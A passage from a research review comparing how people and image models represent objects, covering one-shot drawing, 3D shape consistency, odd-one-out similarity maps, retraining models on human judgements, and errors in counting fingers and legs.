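If a pixel's score is 3 with the example and 2 without it, a guidance strength of 1 gives a guided score of 4, and a strength of 2 gives 5. Stronger guidance made drawings more recognisable but less original. Without guidance, recognisability ranged from 70 to 97 per cent depending on originality, which reached 1.15. At a strength of 2, recognisability was always at least 97 per cent, but originality never went above 0.75.

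Language can't explain the gap, because the models received no words. But the comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because they had to work from one drawing of an unfamiliar category, while people in the online game drew from the name of an object they already knew, such as a cat. A network also scored recognisability, and Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that its scores may not match people's judgements. Neither score measures the parts of a drawing separately, so the gap could come from missing parts or badly drawn ones.

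In a second experiment, 102 people played an online game in which they marked the areas of a drawing that mattered most for recognising it. Boutin and colleagues compared these areas with the places where the example most changed the direction of the model's score. For a cat's head, people picked the ears, while the model emphasised the whole outline. This fits the finding that people rely on a few distinctive parts. However, the game may have encouraged people to choose such parts, because they earned rewards when a classifier recognised the drawing from the revealed areas before time ran out.

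Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Representation Matters*, report that the gap between people and models in one-shot drawing is "almost closed." Their models compress each drawing into 128 numbers and run the diffusion process on those numbers. The two changes to the compression that helped most were placing drawings close to the typical example of their category and reducing how much information the numbers share. Neither change required the model to divide a drawing into parts, so a model may produce drawings nearly as recognisable and original as people's without a part-whole abstraction.

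### The same object from another side

A convincing drawing from one viewpoint may not show that the model represents the object's three-dimensional shape. In *Evaluating the perceptual alignment between generative visual models and human observers*, Bonnen, Peterlinz and colleagues (2024) tested this with the Large Reconstruction Model (LRM), which builds a three-dimensional object from one image and can then draw it from other sides.

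The task uses four images taken from different viewpoints, three of one object and one of a different object. LRM builds an object from each image separately. For each built object, a program then searches for the viewpoints of the other three images and has LRM draw the object from those viewpoints. If images 1 and 2 show the same chair, the chair built from image 1 should look like the one in image 2 when drawn from image 2's viewpoint. The program picks the object whose drawings match the other images least as the odd one out.

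The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and for DINOv2, the recognition model that LRM uses to encode images. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

| Observer | Everyday objects, shape needed | Abstract objects, shape needed | Everyday objects, texture enough | Abstract objects, texture enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85 | 82 | 90 | 93 |
| DINOv2 | 34 | 29 | 89 | 89 |

LRM did about as well as people when texture was enough, but failed in the same two conditions as DINOv2. Four ways of comparing the drawings gave similar results. The task involved no words, and LRM's drawings were good enough to match when texture could help, so neither language nor generally poor rendering explains the failure. The most likely explanation is that LRM didn't recover the shape accurately, a weakness it may have inherited from DINOv2. LRM is quite different from generators that draw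 from text, so its failure doesn't show that they would fail too.

Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of recognition models in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*. Their benchmark, MOCHI, contains over 2,000 sets of three images, and over 500 people completed 35,000 trials. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect answers, people scored 78 and the best model, the largest version of DINOv2, scored 44. For a task of finding the odd one out of three images, those scores correspond to about 85 and 63 per cent correct. A smaller DINOv2 with a thirteenth of the parameters scored 32, so increasing the model's size narrowed the gap with people but left most of it.

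Masked autoencoders of every size tested did no better than chance on MOCHI, although one had outperformed people on DiST, the test with scrambled pictures. This result suggests that what these models learn about how parts fit together is tied to the view in the picture, or at least is hard to extract from the part of the network the researchers used.

Viewing time may explain some of people's advantage over models. People took longer on harder trials, and in earlier experiments they did only about as well as models when they saw the images for less than a tenth of a second. With more time, they can look back and forth between the objects and compare them part by part.

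### What looks wrong to people and to models

In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked people to find faults in 600 pictures that Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX made from deliberately complicated prompts. The analysis used answers from 23 people. About half of the pictures were of people or hands, but only 18 of these looked free of noticeable defects to most participants, compared with 136 of the pictures of objects and scenes.

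Image generators therefore still have trouble with hands and people in complicated scenes. The totals count wrong numbers of fingers together with other faults, such as odd poses and badly formed nails, so we can't tell from them whether a model hasn't learned an object's part structure or renders it poorly. Viewers may also be stricter about hands and faces than about the shape of a rock.

*A comparison of image naturalness perception between humans and image generative models* (Fukiage, 2025) compared people's judgments of how natural images look with estimates from image generators. One experiment used the Thatcher illusion, in which a face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque when upright but much less so when the whole picture is inverted. People rated 140 faces before and after this change, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL estimated how probable the same pictures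 were. People's ratings and the models' estimates both dropped more for upright faces, so both showed the illusion. Upright faces with larger drops in people's ratings also tended to have larger drops in the models' estimates, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.59.

This suggests that the generators have learned how the eyes and mouth sit in an upright face, even if they don't always draw them correctly. They may have learned this from upright views alone, as their trouble with rotated objects also suggests. But people show the same illusion, so relying on upright views doesn't in itself make the generators different from people.

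In the second experiment, Fukiage swapped or flipped objects in computer-made scenes so that the lighting no longer made sense. Both people and models tended to judge the altered scenes less natural, but people were more sensitive, and the correlations between human and model judgments were only 0.22 to 0.26. Poor rendering can't explain the difference, since the models only judged finished pictures. The models may have learned less than people about how light falls on objects, or a wrong shadow, like an extra finger, may cover too few pixels to affect their estimate of naturalness much.

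## Do models group objects by similarity as people do, and what does that say about alignment?

In the MOCHI benchmark, two of the three images showed the same object, so the third was the correct odd one out. Psychologists also use odd-one-out questions without a right answer, because the choices show which things people think of as alike. *Centaur* (2024) reproduces some real trials. In one, the participant saw a ladle, a water bottle and a pug, and picked the pug. In another, the participant saw a prune, nail polish and a diskette, and picked the diskette, for less obvious reasons.

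*VICE* (2022) explains that the participant chooses the most similar pair from three objects, leaving the third as the odd one out. The third object affects which pair people choose. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine, because milk and wine have more in common. Comparing an object with many others therefore shows which of its properties matter to people, without anyone having to define "similar".

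### From millions of choices to a map

The standard human data, called THINGS, cover 1,854 everyday objects, with one photograph of each. These objects can form more than a billion triplets. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 12,340 people judged 4.7 million of these, or about 0.44 per cent.

To fill in the rest, a program gives each object a list of weights, none of them negative and most of them close to zero. The similarity S of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights:

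S(hand, foot) = hand_1 × foot_1 + hand_2 × foot_2 + ...

Two objects are therefore similar if they have high weights in the same places. For a triplet of hand, foot and glove, the predicted probability that someone picks the glove as the odd one out is

exp(S(hand, foot)) / (exp(S(hand, foot)) + exp(S(hand, glove)) + exp(S(foot, glove)))

The program adjusts the weights until they predict the recorded choices as well as possible. Each place in the list is a dimension, which researchers name by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it. In the human data they found 66 dimensions, including "animal-related", "red" and "tubular".

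Here is a small example with invented similarities for people and a model.

| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| hand, foot | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| hand, glove | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| hand, sock | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| foot, glove | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| foot, sock | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| glove, sock | 1.6 | 1.0 |

For people, the exponentials of the similarities are 7.39 for hand and foot, 4.06 for hand and glove, and 1.49 for foot and glove, which add up to 12.94. People should therefore pick the glove as the odd one out 57 per cent of the time (7.39 / 12.94), the foot 31 per cent and the hand 12 per cent. The model usually pairs the hand with the glove, which looks like it, so it picks the foot 64 per cent of the time.

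A common measure of representational alignment is the correlation between two such tables. Subtract each column's average (1.2 for people and 1.1 for the model), multiply the two results for each pair, and add up the products to get 1.32. The squares of the results add up to 2.16 for people and 2.30 for the model, so

r = 1.32 / sqrt(2.16 × 2.30) = 0.59

People and the model differ on the most likely odd one out in all four triplets that these objects can form, even though the correlation looks like fair agreement. The correlation comes largely from the two pairs that both tables rate as least similar, hand with sock and foot with glove. A correlation between real tables may also depend heavily on easy distinctions.

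Researchers can count how often a model makes the same choice as a person. Guessing among three options would match 33 per cent of the time, and disagreement between people sets an upper limit. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts that limit at about 68 per cent and reports that representations taken from language models fall short of it.

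### Language models rely more on meaning

Du and colleagues gave the same triplets to two models that are now old. The language model GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and descriptions, and the vision-language model Gemini Pro Vision received their photographs. The researchers then built a 66-dimensional map for each model, to match the human one.

Thirty-one of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension. Both models had dimensions for animals, food, transport and technology. The resemblance is real, but some of the matches may be weak, because a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation. The models lacked the human dimensions for white, red, black and several simple shapes, and instead had narrower categories such as vegetables, livestock and headwear. In some triplets, people chose by colour where GPT-3.5 chose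 by a property such as "protective".

Du and colleagues also report how accurately each map predicts new choices by the model or people it came from. The accuracy was 57 per cent for GPT-3.5, 63 per cent for Gemini and 64 per cent for people. These figures do not measure how closely the models agree with people.

A model's answers may also group objects differently from its internal activity. Du and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model whose internal activity can be inspected. A similarity table built from its answers correlated at 0.70 with the human table, while a table built from its image encoder correlated at 0.42. The two model tables correlated at 0.38 with each other. Some of the human-like structure in the answers may therefore come from the language part of the model rather than from how it encodes pictures.

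How closely a model matches people can also depend on which of its layers is compared. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that convolutional networks matched people best in their final layer, while transformers trained on captioned pictures matched them best in their middle layers.

Whether a language model groups objects as people do can depend on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) argues that people's concepts keep much the same structure across tasks, while language models' concepts don't. A map of objects built from the features a language model listed accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of how similar pairs of objects were, while a map built from the model's odd-one-out choices accounted for 69 per cent.

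### Vision networks rely more on appearance

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the recognition model VGG-16. VGG-16 can't answer questions, so they computed its choices from the activity of its second-to-last layer. They used 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects.

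The network's similarity table correlated with people's at 0.55. Two raters then judged whether each dimension concerned appearance or meaning, without knowing whether it came from the network or from people. Most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, but many of the network's concerned appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned from captions.

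Du and colleagues describe people as relying more on appearance than models do, while Mahner and colleagues describe them as relying more on meaning. Both studies used the same human choices but compared them with different kinds of model. People seem to rely on meaning less than a language model does, but more than a network trained to label photographs.

VGG-16 also had dimensions for roundness, boxiness and tube shape. But it usually classified the cue-conflict images by texture, so a network can evidently represent simple shapes without relying on them when it labels an image.

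A model's dimension can differ from the human one even when the same label fits both. VGG-16 had a dimension that matched people's "animal-related" one fairly well, but cages and mesh scored high on it and some animals scored very low. Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to find which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network made the same choice but relied on very different dimensions. Error consistency has the same limitation, because it measures whether people and models make mistakes on the same items, not whether they relied on the same features.

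### Training models on human similarity judgements

In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found that a network's training data and objective affected its agreement with people much more than its size or design did. They also fitted a linear transformation of a network's activity to one set of human judgements, which substantially improved agreement on two other sets. Because such a transformation can only reweight and recombine what a network already represents, much of the information behind people's choices must already have been there, but weighted differently from how people weight it.

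Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, turned this into a way to retrain models. They started with a large vision model, the teacher, and learned a linear transformation that made its choices on the THINGS triplets resemble people's. The transformation also had to reproduce how much people disagreed, as estimated with VICE, while a penalty limited changes to which images were close neighbours. The teacher then agreed with people on 61.7 per cent of triplets, against a limit of 66.7 per cent.

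Muttenthaler and colleagues then used the teacher in place of human judges. They sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and made ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. The teacher estimated how likely each image in a triplet was to be the odd one out, and they trained other vision models to match these estimates.

The researchers collected new human choices for three kinds of triplet to test the results. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models agreed with the majority of people. The last column shows how well people agreed with one another.

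| Triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different categories | 36 to 57 | 66 to 69 | 62 |
| All from one category | 46 to 63 | 59 to 63 | 66 |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70 to 94 | up to 93 | 89 |

Before retraining, the worst model did little better than guessing when the objects came from very different categories. One network, for example, placed lizards near plants and fruit with a similar texture, colour or background, and retraining moved the lizards closer to other animals. The models could score higher than people by capturing the average choice, because individuals often depart from the majority.

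Retraining also made the models' uncertainty more like people's. For triplets of very different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

The models also improved at some ordinary tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues had four models classify images in ten collections after seeing one labelled example of each class, and accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases. On photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that human-like categories are useful to a vision model. However, the researchers chose the triplets in a way that already emphasised categories, so the gains can't all be attributed to the human judgements.

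### A human preference for regular shapes

People find regular shapes easier to tell apart than irregular ones. In experiments by Sablé-Meyer and colleagues, people looked for the odd one out among six four-sided shapes. Five were the same shape in different sizes and orientations, and the sixth had one corner moved. People made the fewest errors with squares and rectangles and the most with irregular shapes. Monkeys did better than chance, but regularity made no difference to their accuracy or to that of CorNet, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system.

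Marjieh, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity*, trained this preference into CorNet without using any human answers. They described each shape by the presence (1) or absence (0) of features such as equal sides, equal angles and right angles, and defined the similarity of two shapes by

log similarity is proportional to -(sum of (feature in shape 1 - feature in shape 2)²)

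With those three features, a square is (1, 1, 1), a rectangle (0, 1, 1) and an irregular shape (0, 0, 0). The square differs from the rectangle in one feature and from the irregular shape in all three, so the sums are 1 and 3. Training moved similar shapes closer together in the network's internal representation and dissimilar ones further apart.

After this, CorNet's errors rose with irregularity (rank correlation 0.88) and matched people's errors better than monkeys'. When the researchers instead trained CorNet to name the 11 types of shape, its errors matched the monkeys' better. A third version, which learned to treat cropped, rotated and blurred copies of an image as the same, made fewer errors than people, probably because the test also used rotated copies. But its errors showed no significant effect of regularity, so a model can be better than people at a task and still be less like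 them.

This comes closer to part structure than grouping lizards with other animals does, because a shape's regularity depends on how its sides relate to one another. But every shape in the experiment had four sides, so learning to count them would not have helped the network.

### What people would do in a scene

Knowing an object also includes knowing what one can do with it. Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, tested this knowledge with whole scenes. They collected descriptions of 40 unpublished photographs from 2,043 people and 18 vision-language models. The 15 tasks included naming objects, imagining smells and judging how safe a place felt. Three were about possible actions, or affordances: listing things one might do in the scene, telling a blind person how to walk through it, and saying where one could sit.

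Many of these tasks have no right answer, so the researchers turned each description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measured distances between the lists. Their score is

score = (d - L) / (U - L)

where d is the distance between the model's descriptions and people's, L is how far one person's description typically lies from other people's for the same photograph, and U is roughly how far it would lie if it described a different photograph. If L is 0.3, U is 0.8 and d is 0.4, the score is 0.2. A score of 0 means that the model's descriptions are as close to people's as people's are to one another.

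The models came fairly close to people on general knowledge, such as naming objects. Their scores on possible actions were about 0.18 higher than the average for the other kinds of task. Better prompts helped with feelings, sensations and predictions, but not with actions.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the models had trouble working out a scene's layout from a photograph by replacing the photographs with written descriptions that gave distances and directions. The average score of six models on walking and sitting worsened from 0.16 to 0.22, whereas 800 people who read the same descriptions scored 0.11. They conclude that the image encoder isn't the cause of the models' poor scores. This is convincing for sitting, where people scored 0.04, but less so for walking, where people scored 0.18, so the descriptions must have left out something useful.

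Rosenberg and colleagues infer that pictures and text aren't enough to learn what people know about possible actions. But the score measures how unusual an answer is, not whether it is wrong, so a model scores worse for suggesting a good seat that nobody else mentioned. Rosenberg and colleagues also found that captions seldom mention what one could do in a scene, probably because it is obvious to people. If so, captions that did mention it might close part of the gap between models and people.

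### A hand near a foot

The THINGS triplets never compare two hands, because each object appears in only one photograph. A model that represents every hand in the same way, regardless of the number of fingers, could therefore still place hands near feet and far from hammers, as people do, and even make the most common human choice on every triplet.

A model can therefore agree with people about which objects are similar and still fail in the ways described in earlier sections. A network that doesn't detect that the lower half of a bear faces the wrong way can still group bears with wolves. Retraining it on human judgements may move lizards away from plants without making it learn how many legs a lizard has.

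In *CoCoG*, Wei, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to turn CLIP's encoding of a picture into 42 dimensions that predict people's odd-one-out choices. The predictions were right 64 per cent of the time, close to the highest accuracy possible. They then used these dimensions to control what the image generator SDXL draws. Raising the weight of "colourful", for example, produced a more colourful object. But SDXL also drew six-fingered hands more often than the other generators Juneja and Kumar checked, and controlling it with human-like dimensions such as "home tools" and "baked food" gives no reason to expect it to draw hands with five fingers.

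An odd-one-out test meant to measure knowledge of parts might show an open hand with five fingers, a fist, and an open hand with six fingers. A model that groups hands by their outline would pick the fist, but many people might too, since the question doesn't mention fingers. To measure knowledge of parts, the test would have to ask which hand has the wrong parts, and then it would no longer measure similarity.

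### Does thinking like people make a model safer?

In AI research, "alignment" also means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and some researchers hope that representational alignment will help with this. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite concerns about the trustworthiness and safety of current systems and argue that it is important to find out why they sometimes fail. They say one likely reason is that models organise concepts differently from people, and they propose using human judgements to correct this.

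If someone giving an instruction uses a picture of a lizard as an example of an animal, a model that groups lizards with plants may apply the instruction to the wrong things. A model with human-like categories is more likely to generalise as the person intended. If the model were also unsure in the cases that people find hard, its uncertainty could show when to check its answer. In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking*, Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the researchers, calls the work a step towards more interpretable AI.

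These arguments are reasonable, and the gains in accuracy on unfamiliar images support them. But the experiments measured how models classify and compare pictures, not whether a system follows instructions or avoids harm.

Agreement with people also doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as they expect. Mahner and colleagues found identical choices that relied on different dimensions, and such choices could come apart in a new situation. If a model's "animal" dimension also responds to cages, its answers may look right until it sees an empty cage. (The two skulls of Kumar and colleagues are a similar warning against judging a network by its output.)

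A model that fully shares people's concepts could use them to understand people, but also to influence people against their interests. Wei and colleagues present their system as a tool for manipulating similarity judgements, making a picture seem more like one reference image than another. They intend it for research on human cognition, and their demonstration appears to use predicted choices rather than real participants' choices.

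A model doesn't need to resemble people in every way to be useful. The version of CorNet that made the fewest errors on four-sided shapes didn't have the human pattern of errors, and a safety inspection system would be worse if it shared people's lapses of attention. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that human judgement is full of flaws and contradictions, and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

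Concepts may differ between individuals and cultures, which raises the question of whose judgements a model should learn. The THINGS choices came from right-handed online workers, and Du and colleagues note that such a group probably over-represents English speakers who are comfortable with technology. They expect this to matter little for judging how similar everyday objects are. It could matter more for disputed concepts such as harm, which THINGS does not cover because it contains only objects that can be photographed.

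## Have larger and newer models removed the differences from people, or made them harder to see?

Many of the models in these experiments are old, and both image generators and recognition models have since improved. The newer ones may have learned more of what people know about objects, or they may handle ordinary cases so well that the remaining differences show only in unusual ones, such as an animal with five legs or a chair seen from below.

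### Hands in late 2026

By the middle of 2026, journalists were writing about badly drawn hands as a thing of the past. In *The Terminally Online Mourners Who Miss the Days When AI Made Mistakes*, Wilson (2026) described people nostalgic for the ten-fingered hands and deformed horses of old image models. In *AI image generators have escaped nightmare fingers*, Vargas (2026) tested Meta Muse, Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, and reported that the obvious failures were fading but the new flaws were "harder to laugh off".

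That is a big change from 2023, when the hands that Juneja and Kumar generated most often had six fingers. But an informal test can't show that the errors have gone. If a generator gets one hand in 20 wrong, a tester still has about a 21 per cent chance (0.95^30) of seeing 30 correct hands in a row. None of the three companies seems to have published a finger error rate for these generators, and nobody else seems to have measured one.

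Generative models still make mistakes in difficult scenes. Few of the complicated pictures of people and hands that Hu, Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 looked free of faults. In September, Foley (2026) set readers a puzzle in *Can you spot all the clues*, using a generated "photo" with many more errors than one notices at first. Because the picture was chosen for its errors, it can't show how common they are, but it does show how many a casual viewer can miss.

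An image product could draw every hand correctly for reasons other than what its generator had learned. *HandCraft* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to repair hands after a generator has drawn them. One program finds the malformed hand, and another estimates the person's pose, including where the joints of the hand should be. The system then scales, moves and rotates a ready-made template of a correct hand to fit, and mirrors it if it is for the wrong side of the body. An image editor then redraws only that part of the picture, using the template as a guide.

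The number of fingers comes from the template, and the generator learns nothing. There is no sign that 2026 products work this way, but outsiders can't rule it out because they see only the finished pictures.

### Clearer pictures with the wrong number of fingers

*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* provides the most detailed measurements of finger counts, but it used older models. The researchers took a diffusion model trained to generate faces and trained it further on 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five visible fingers. They generated 5,050 hands for each of several settings, and repeated this with three random seeds. A classifier set aside pictures too blurred or deformed to count, and a detector counted the fingertips in the rest. When people checked 500 pictures, the classifier was right more than 96 per cent of the time and the detector more than 99 per cent.

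The settings differ in the number of steps and in the method. A first-order method uses the network's current prediction throughout each step, while a second-order method also accounts for how the prediction changes during the step. Neither adds randomness after the start, whereas the original method takes 1,000 steps and adds a little new noise as it goes.

The table shows the results in per cent. The last column divides the wrong counts by the share of pictures clear enough to count.

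| Method | Steps | Too unclear to count | Wrong number of fingers | Wrong number, among clear pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 25 | 18.06 | 12.95 | 15.8 |
| First-order | 50 | 12.51 | 13.85 | 15.8 |
| First-order | 100 | 10.63 | 14.55 | 16.3 |
| Second-order | 25 | 9.33 | 14.48 | 16.0 |
| Second-order | 50 | 7.22 | 15.99 | 17.2 |
| Second-order | 100 | 8.94 | 15.43 | 16.9 |
| Original, with fresh noise | 1,000 | 2.39 | 10.75 | 11.0 |

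With the first-order method, going from 25 to 100 steps left far fewer pictures unclear, but more pictures had the wrong number of fingers. Among the clear pictures, the share with the wrong number hardly changed. Most of the increase can be explained more simply than the paper explains it. Fingers can be counted only in a clear picture, so a six-fingered hand that was too blurred to count after 25 steps would be recorded as an error after 100. The paper instead concludes that extra steps make counting errors worse, and suggests that they may amplify small local inconsistencies.

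The original method did better on both clarity and correct counts, so the two can improve together. It differs from the others in its number of steps and its use of fresh noise, and the experiment doesn't show which helped. Fresh noise might let later steps undo an early mistake about the number of fingers.

The results were different for simpler pictures. The researchers also trained models on images containing at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, or at most one mug, one apple and one clock. Going from 25 to 100 first-order steps reduced counting errors from 3.5 to 2.3 per cent for the shapes and from 10.0 to 8.9 per cent for the objects. Nearly all of these pictures were clear, so sorting them by clarity doesn't explain the reduction.

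The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard measure of picture quality, didn't reliably track the counting errors. It uses a recognition network to extract features from real and generated pictures, then compares the averages and spread of those features. A lower score is better. Across the settings, FID correlated strongly with the share of unclear pictures (above 0.88), but its correlation with counting errors was weak and changed direction between datasets. For the hands, FID improved from 29.9 to 25.2 between 25 and 100 first-order steps, while the share of wrong counts rose. A developer who used such a score to choose between two models could pick the one that makes more counting errors.

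The researchers also generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a general image generator, using ten prompts for a single hand with visible fingers. Changing the number of steps and the method had much the same effect as it did with the smaller model, and FID again tracked unclear pictures much more closely than wrong finger counts.

These experiments changed how a fixed network produces its pictures. They show that polish and learned structure don't always improve together. Because the experiments didn't vary the network's size, they can't show that larger models gain polish without learning structure.

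### Training with outlines

The researchers then trained the model to produce a silhouette of each hand along with the photograph. The silhouettes are similar to the skeletons that Yang and colleagues added. The idea is that a model can learn the number of fingers more easily from a simple shape than from a detailed picture.

Adding outlines worked well for the smaller model. With 100 first-order steps, the share of unclear pictures fell from 10.6 to 2.3 per cent and the share with the wrong number of fingers fell from 14.6 to 10.5 per cent. Among clear pictures, wrong counts fell from 16.3 to 10.8 per cent, so the model got better at counting. FID worsened from 25.2 to 34.7, which is another reason not to rely on it here. However, the version with outlines was trained for 120,000 steps and the ordinary version for 80,000, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

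The results were mixed for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early general-purpose generator. With 25 first-order steps, training with outlines reduced the share of clear pictures with the wrong number of fingers from 34 to 28 per cent, but with 100 steps it raised the share from 36 to 41 per cent. With 50 steps, the share was about 34 per cent with or without the training. This was a weak test of the method because the researchers froze most of the network during this training.

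The results without outlines are more surprising, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew much clearer hands than the model that had started from faces but got the number of fingers wrong much more often. After both models were trained on the same hand photographs, fewer than 1 per cent of Stable Diffusion's pictures were too unclear for the fingers to be counted, compared with 18 per cent of the other model's. About a third of Stable Diffusion's pictures had the wrong number of fingers, compared with 13 per cent. The two models differ in too many ways to say what caused this.

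A generated hand can also have the right number of fingers and still be wrong. The detector detects only fingertips, so it accepted hands with two thumbs, and hands with five middle fingers and no thumb. As wrong counts become rarer, errors like these will make up more of the remaining errors, and a test that only counts fingers will miss them.

### Asking for an unusual number of parts

A generator that always draws five fingers may only be reproducing familiar hands. One way to test this is to ask for a hand with six. Anyone who thinks of a hand as a palm with fingers attached can draw a sixth, even if clumsily.

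Nobody seems to have measured how often the generators of 2026 draw a six-fingered hand on request. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. To make test pictures for vision-language models, they had Google's Gemini edit pictures of animals to have a specific number of legs, from one to five. Two people who didn't know the intended number counted the legs in each picture. The researchers kept a picture only if both people gave the intended number and found the picture clear and realistic.

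Only 110 of the 302 edited pictures (36 per cent) passed. The pass rate was 89 per cent when Gemini changed an animal's colour and 90 per cent when it changed the shape of a traffic sign. Gemini could evidently follow an instruction to make something look unusual, but had particular trouble with the number of legs. The 36 per cent is a lower limit on how often the number was right, because some pictures failed for other reasons, such as a blurred boundary between two legs. An animal with an unusual number of legs is also harder to draw convincingly than one with an unusual colour.

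An earlier Gemini model could add a leg at least sometimes. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked it to add one leg to each of 100 well-known animals and got good pictures of 91. They picked the best picture of each animal by hand, so this doesn't show how often the model succeeded.

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested newer generators on unusual requests. They wrote three prompts for each of 1,092 scenarios. The first describes an ordinary scene. The second changes a law of nature and describes the visible result, and the third changes the law but leaves the generator to work out the result. Vision-language models scored the pictures from 0 to 1.

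All 14 generators did worse when the laws changed, but the size of the drop varied. According to one of the two judges, SANA 1.5, an open model, fell from 0.75 on ordinary prompts to 0.30 when the prompt described the result and 0.17 when it didn't. Google's Nano Banana Pro fell from 0.93 to 0.76 and 0.67, respectively. When the prompt described the result, Nano Banana Pro lost less than a fifth of its score, while SANA lost more than half. If better models merely had stronger habits, we would expect them to lose more. However, the scenarios didn't test numbers of parts, and the judges agreed with people less on the altered scenes than on the whole set.

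Lei and colleagues also tested whether naming a thing leads models to generate its usual appearance. Replacing the names of the important objects or attributes with descriptions raised the scores of ten open models by 0.01 to 0.09. This tendency therefore seems to depend partly on particular words, but most of the models' difficulty remained when those words were removed.

A prompt for an unusual number of whole objects is simpler, because the objects don't have to be attached to anything. *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026) compared FLUX.2 klein with the older Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on requests for 2 to 30 objects of 64 kinds. The number of objects in the newer model's pictures loosely tracked the number requested up to 25, but not at 30.

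Whether the newer model was better depended on who or what counted the objects. For requests of 12 or more, it was clearly better at drawing more objects when asked for more according to one automatic counter, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance according to two others. The counters failed on the newer model's crowded pictures, which made it harder to see whether the model had improved.

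### Counting the legs of altered animals

Vo and colleagues used their pictures to test whether vision-language models count what they see. The pictures showed 68 mammals with five legs and 23 birds with three, each at three sizes. The researchers asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had.

The models made no mistakes on ordinary pictures. They answered correctly for only 2.5 per cent of the altered mammals and 1 per cent of the altered birds. Poor counting alone wouldn't produce scores this low, since random guesses between three, four and five would be right about a third of the time. Across the whole test, which also included altered logos, flags and chessboards, 76 per cent of the answers matched the familiar version.

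Models can make the same error with hands. *CDH-Bench* (2026) describes a model that was shown a person with five fingers on one hand and six on the other. The model answered that both hands had five. This is a single example, and the question was confusing because it asked whether the picture showed one arrangement "and not" the other.

Such a mistake could mean that the model can't count the legs or fingers in a picture, or that it can count them but answers from memory. Wang and colleagues tried to tell these apart by first showing models up to 32 worked examples, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". If a model can't count legs, a few examples shouldn't help much. They tested newer models than Vo and colleagues did, and their tasks also covered colours, traffic signs, directions and positions.

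The examples helped a great deal. With 16 of them, Qwen3-VL 32B (a model with 32 billion parameters) became 33 percentage points more accurate on altered animals. A version with 235 billion parameters gained 29 points, but versions with 4 and 8 billion gained only 11 and 9. Across all five tasks, counting ordinary and altered pictures together, accuracy rose from 75 to 87 per cent for Gemma-4 31B and from 44 to 75 per cent for Qwen3.5 27B.

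Some of the gain may come from models learning that animals in this test often have an odd number of legs, since up to half of the examples showed altered pictures. Accuracy on ordinary animals did fall, by about 7 points for Qwen3-VL 32B. But expecting an odd number isn't enough to determine whether a bird has one leg, three or five.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it uses no examples. Wang and colleagues found the parts of a model's internal representation of a picture that stood for the kind of animal, such as "peacock", and blocked them while the model answered. Gemma-4 31B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 41 to 59 per cent. Blocking the same number of other parts, chosen at random, helped less, so recognising the animal was interfering with counting its legs.

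The larger models could often count legs but didn't unless something prompted them to, which is again the distinction between competence and performance. A person can also get the number wrong at a glance, but would normally count the legs of a three-legged peacock if asked to.

The examples helped less when the animal had four or five legs. Wang and colleagues also tested pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, where the model has no familiar number to rely on, and the examples didn't reliably help. For larger numbers, the model's ability to count was itself weak.

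There seem to be no published scores for the newest closed models on either set of altered animals. Wang and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning in their main tests. In Vo and colleagues' experiments, longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40 per cent on some of the questions, but even longer reasoning then lowered it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so none of these scores should be taken as the limit of what current models can do.

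### Recognising objects from fragments

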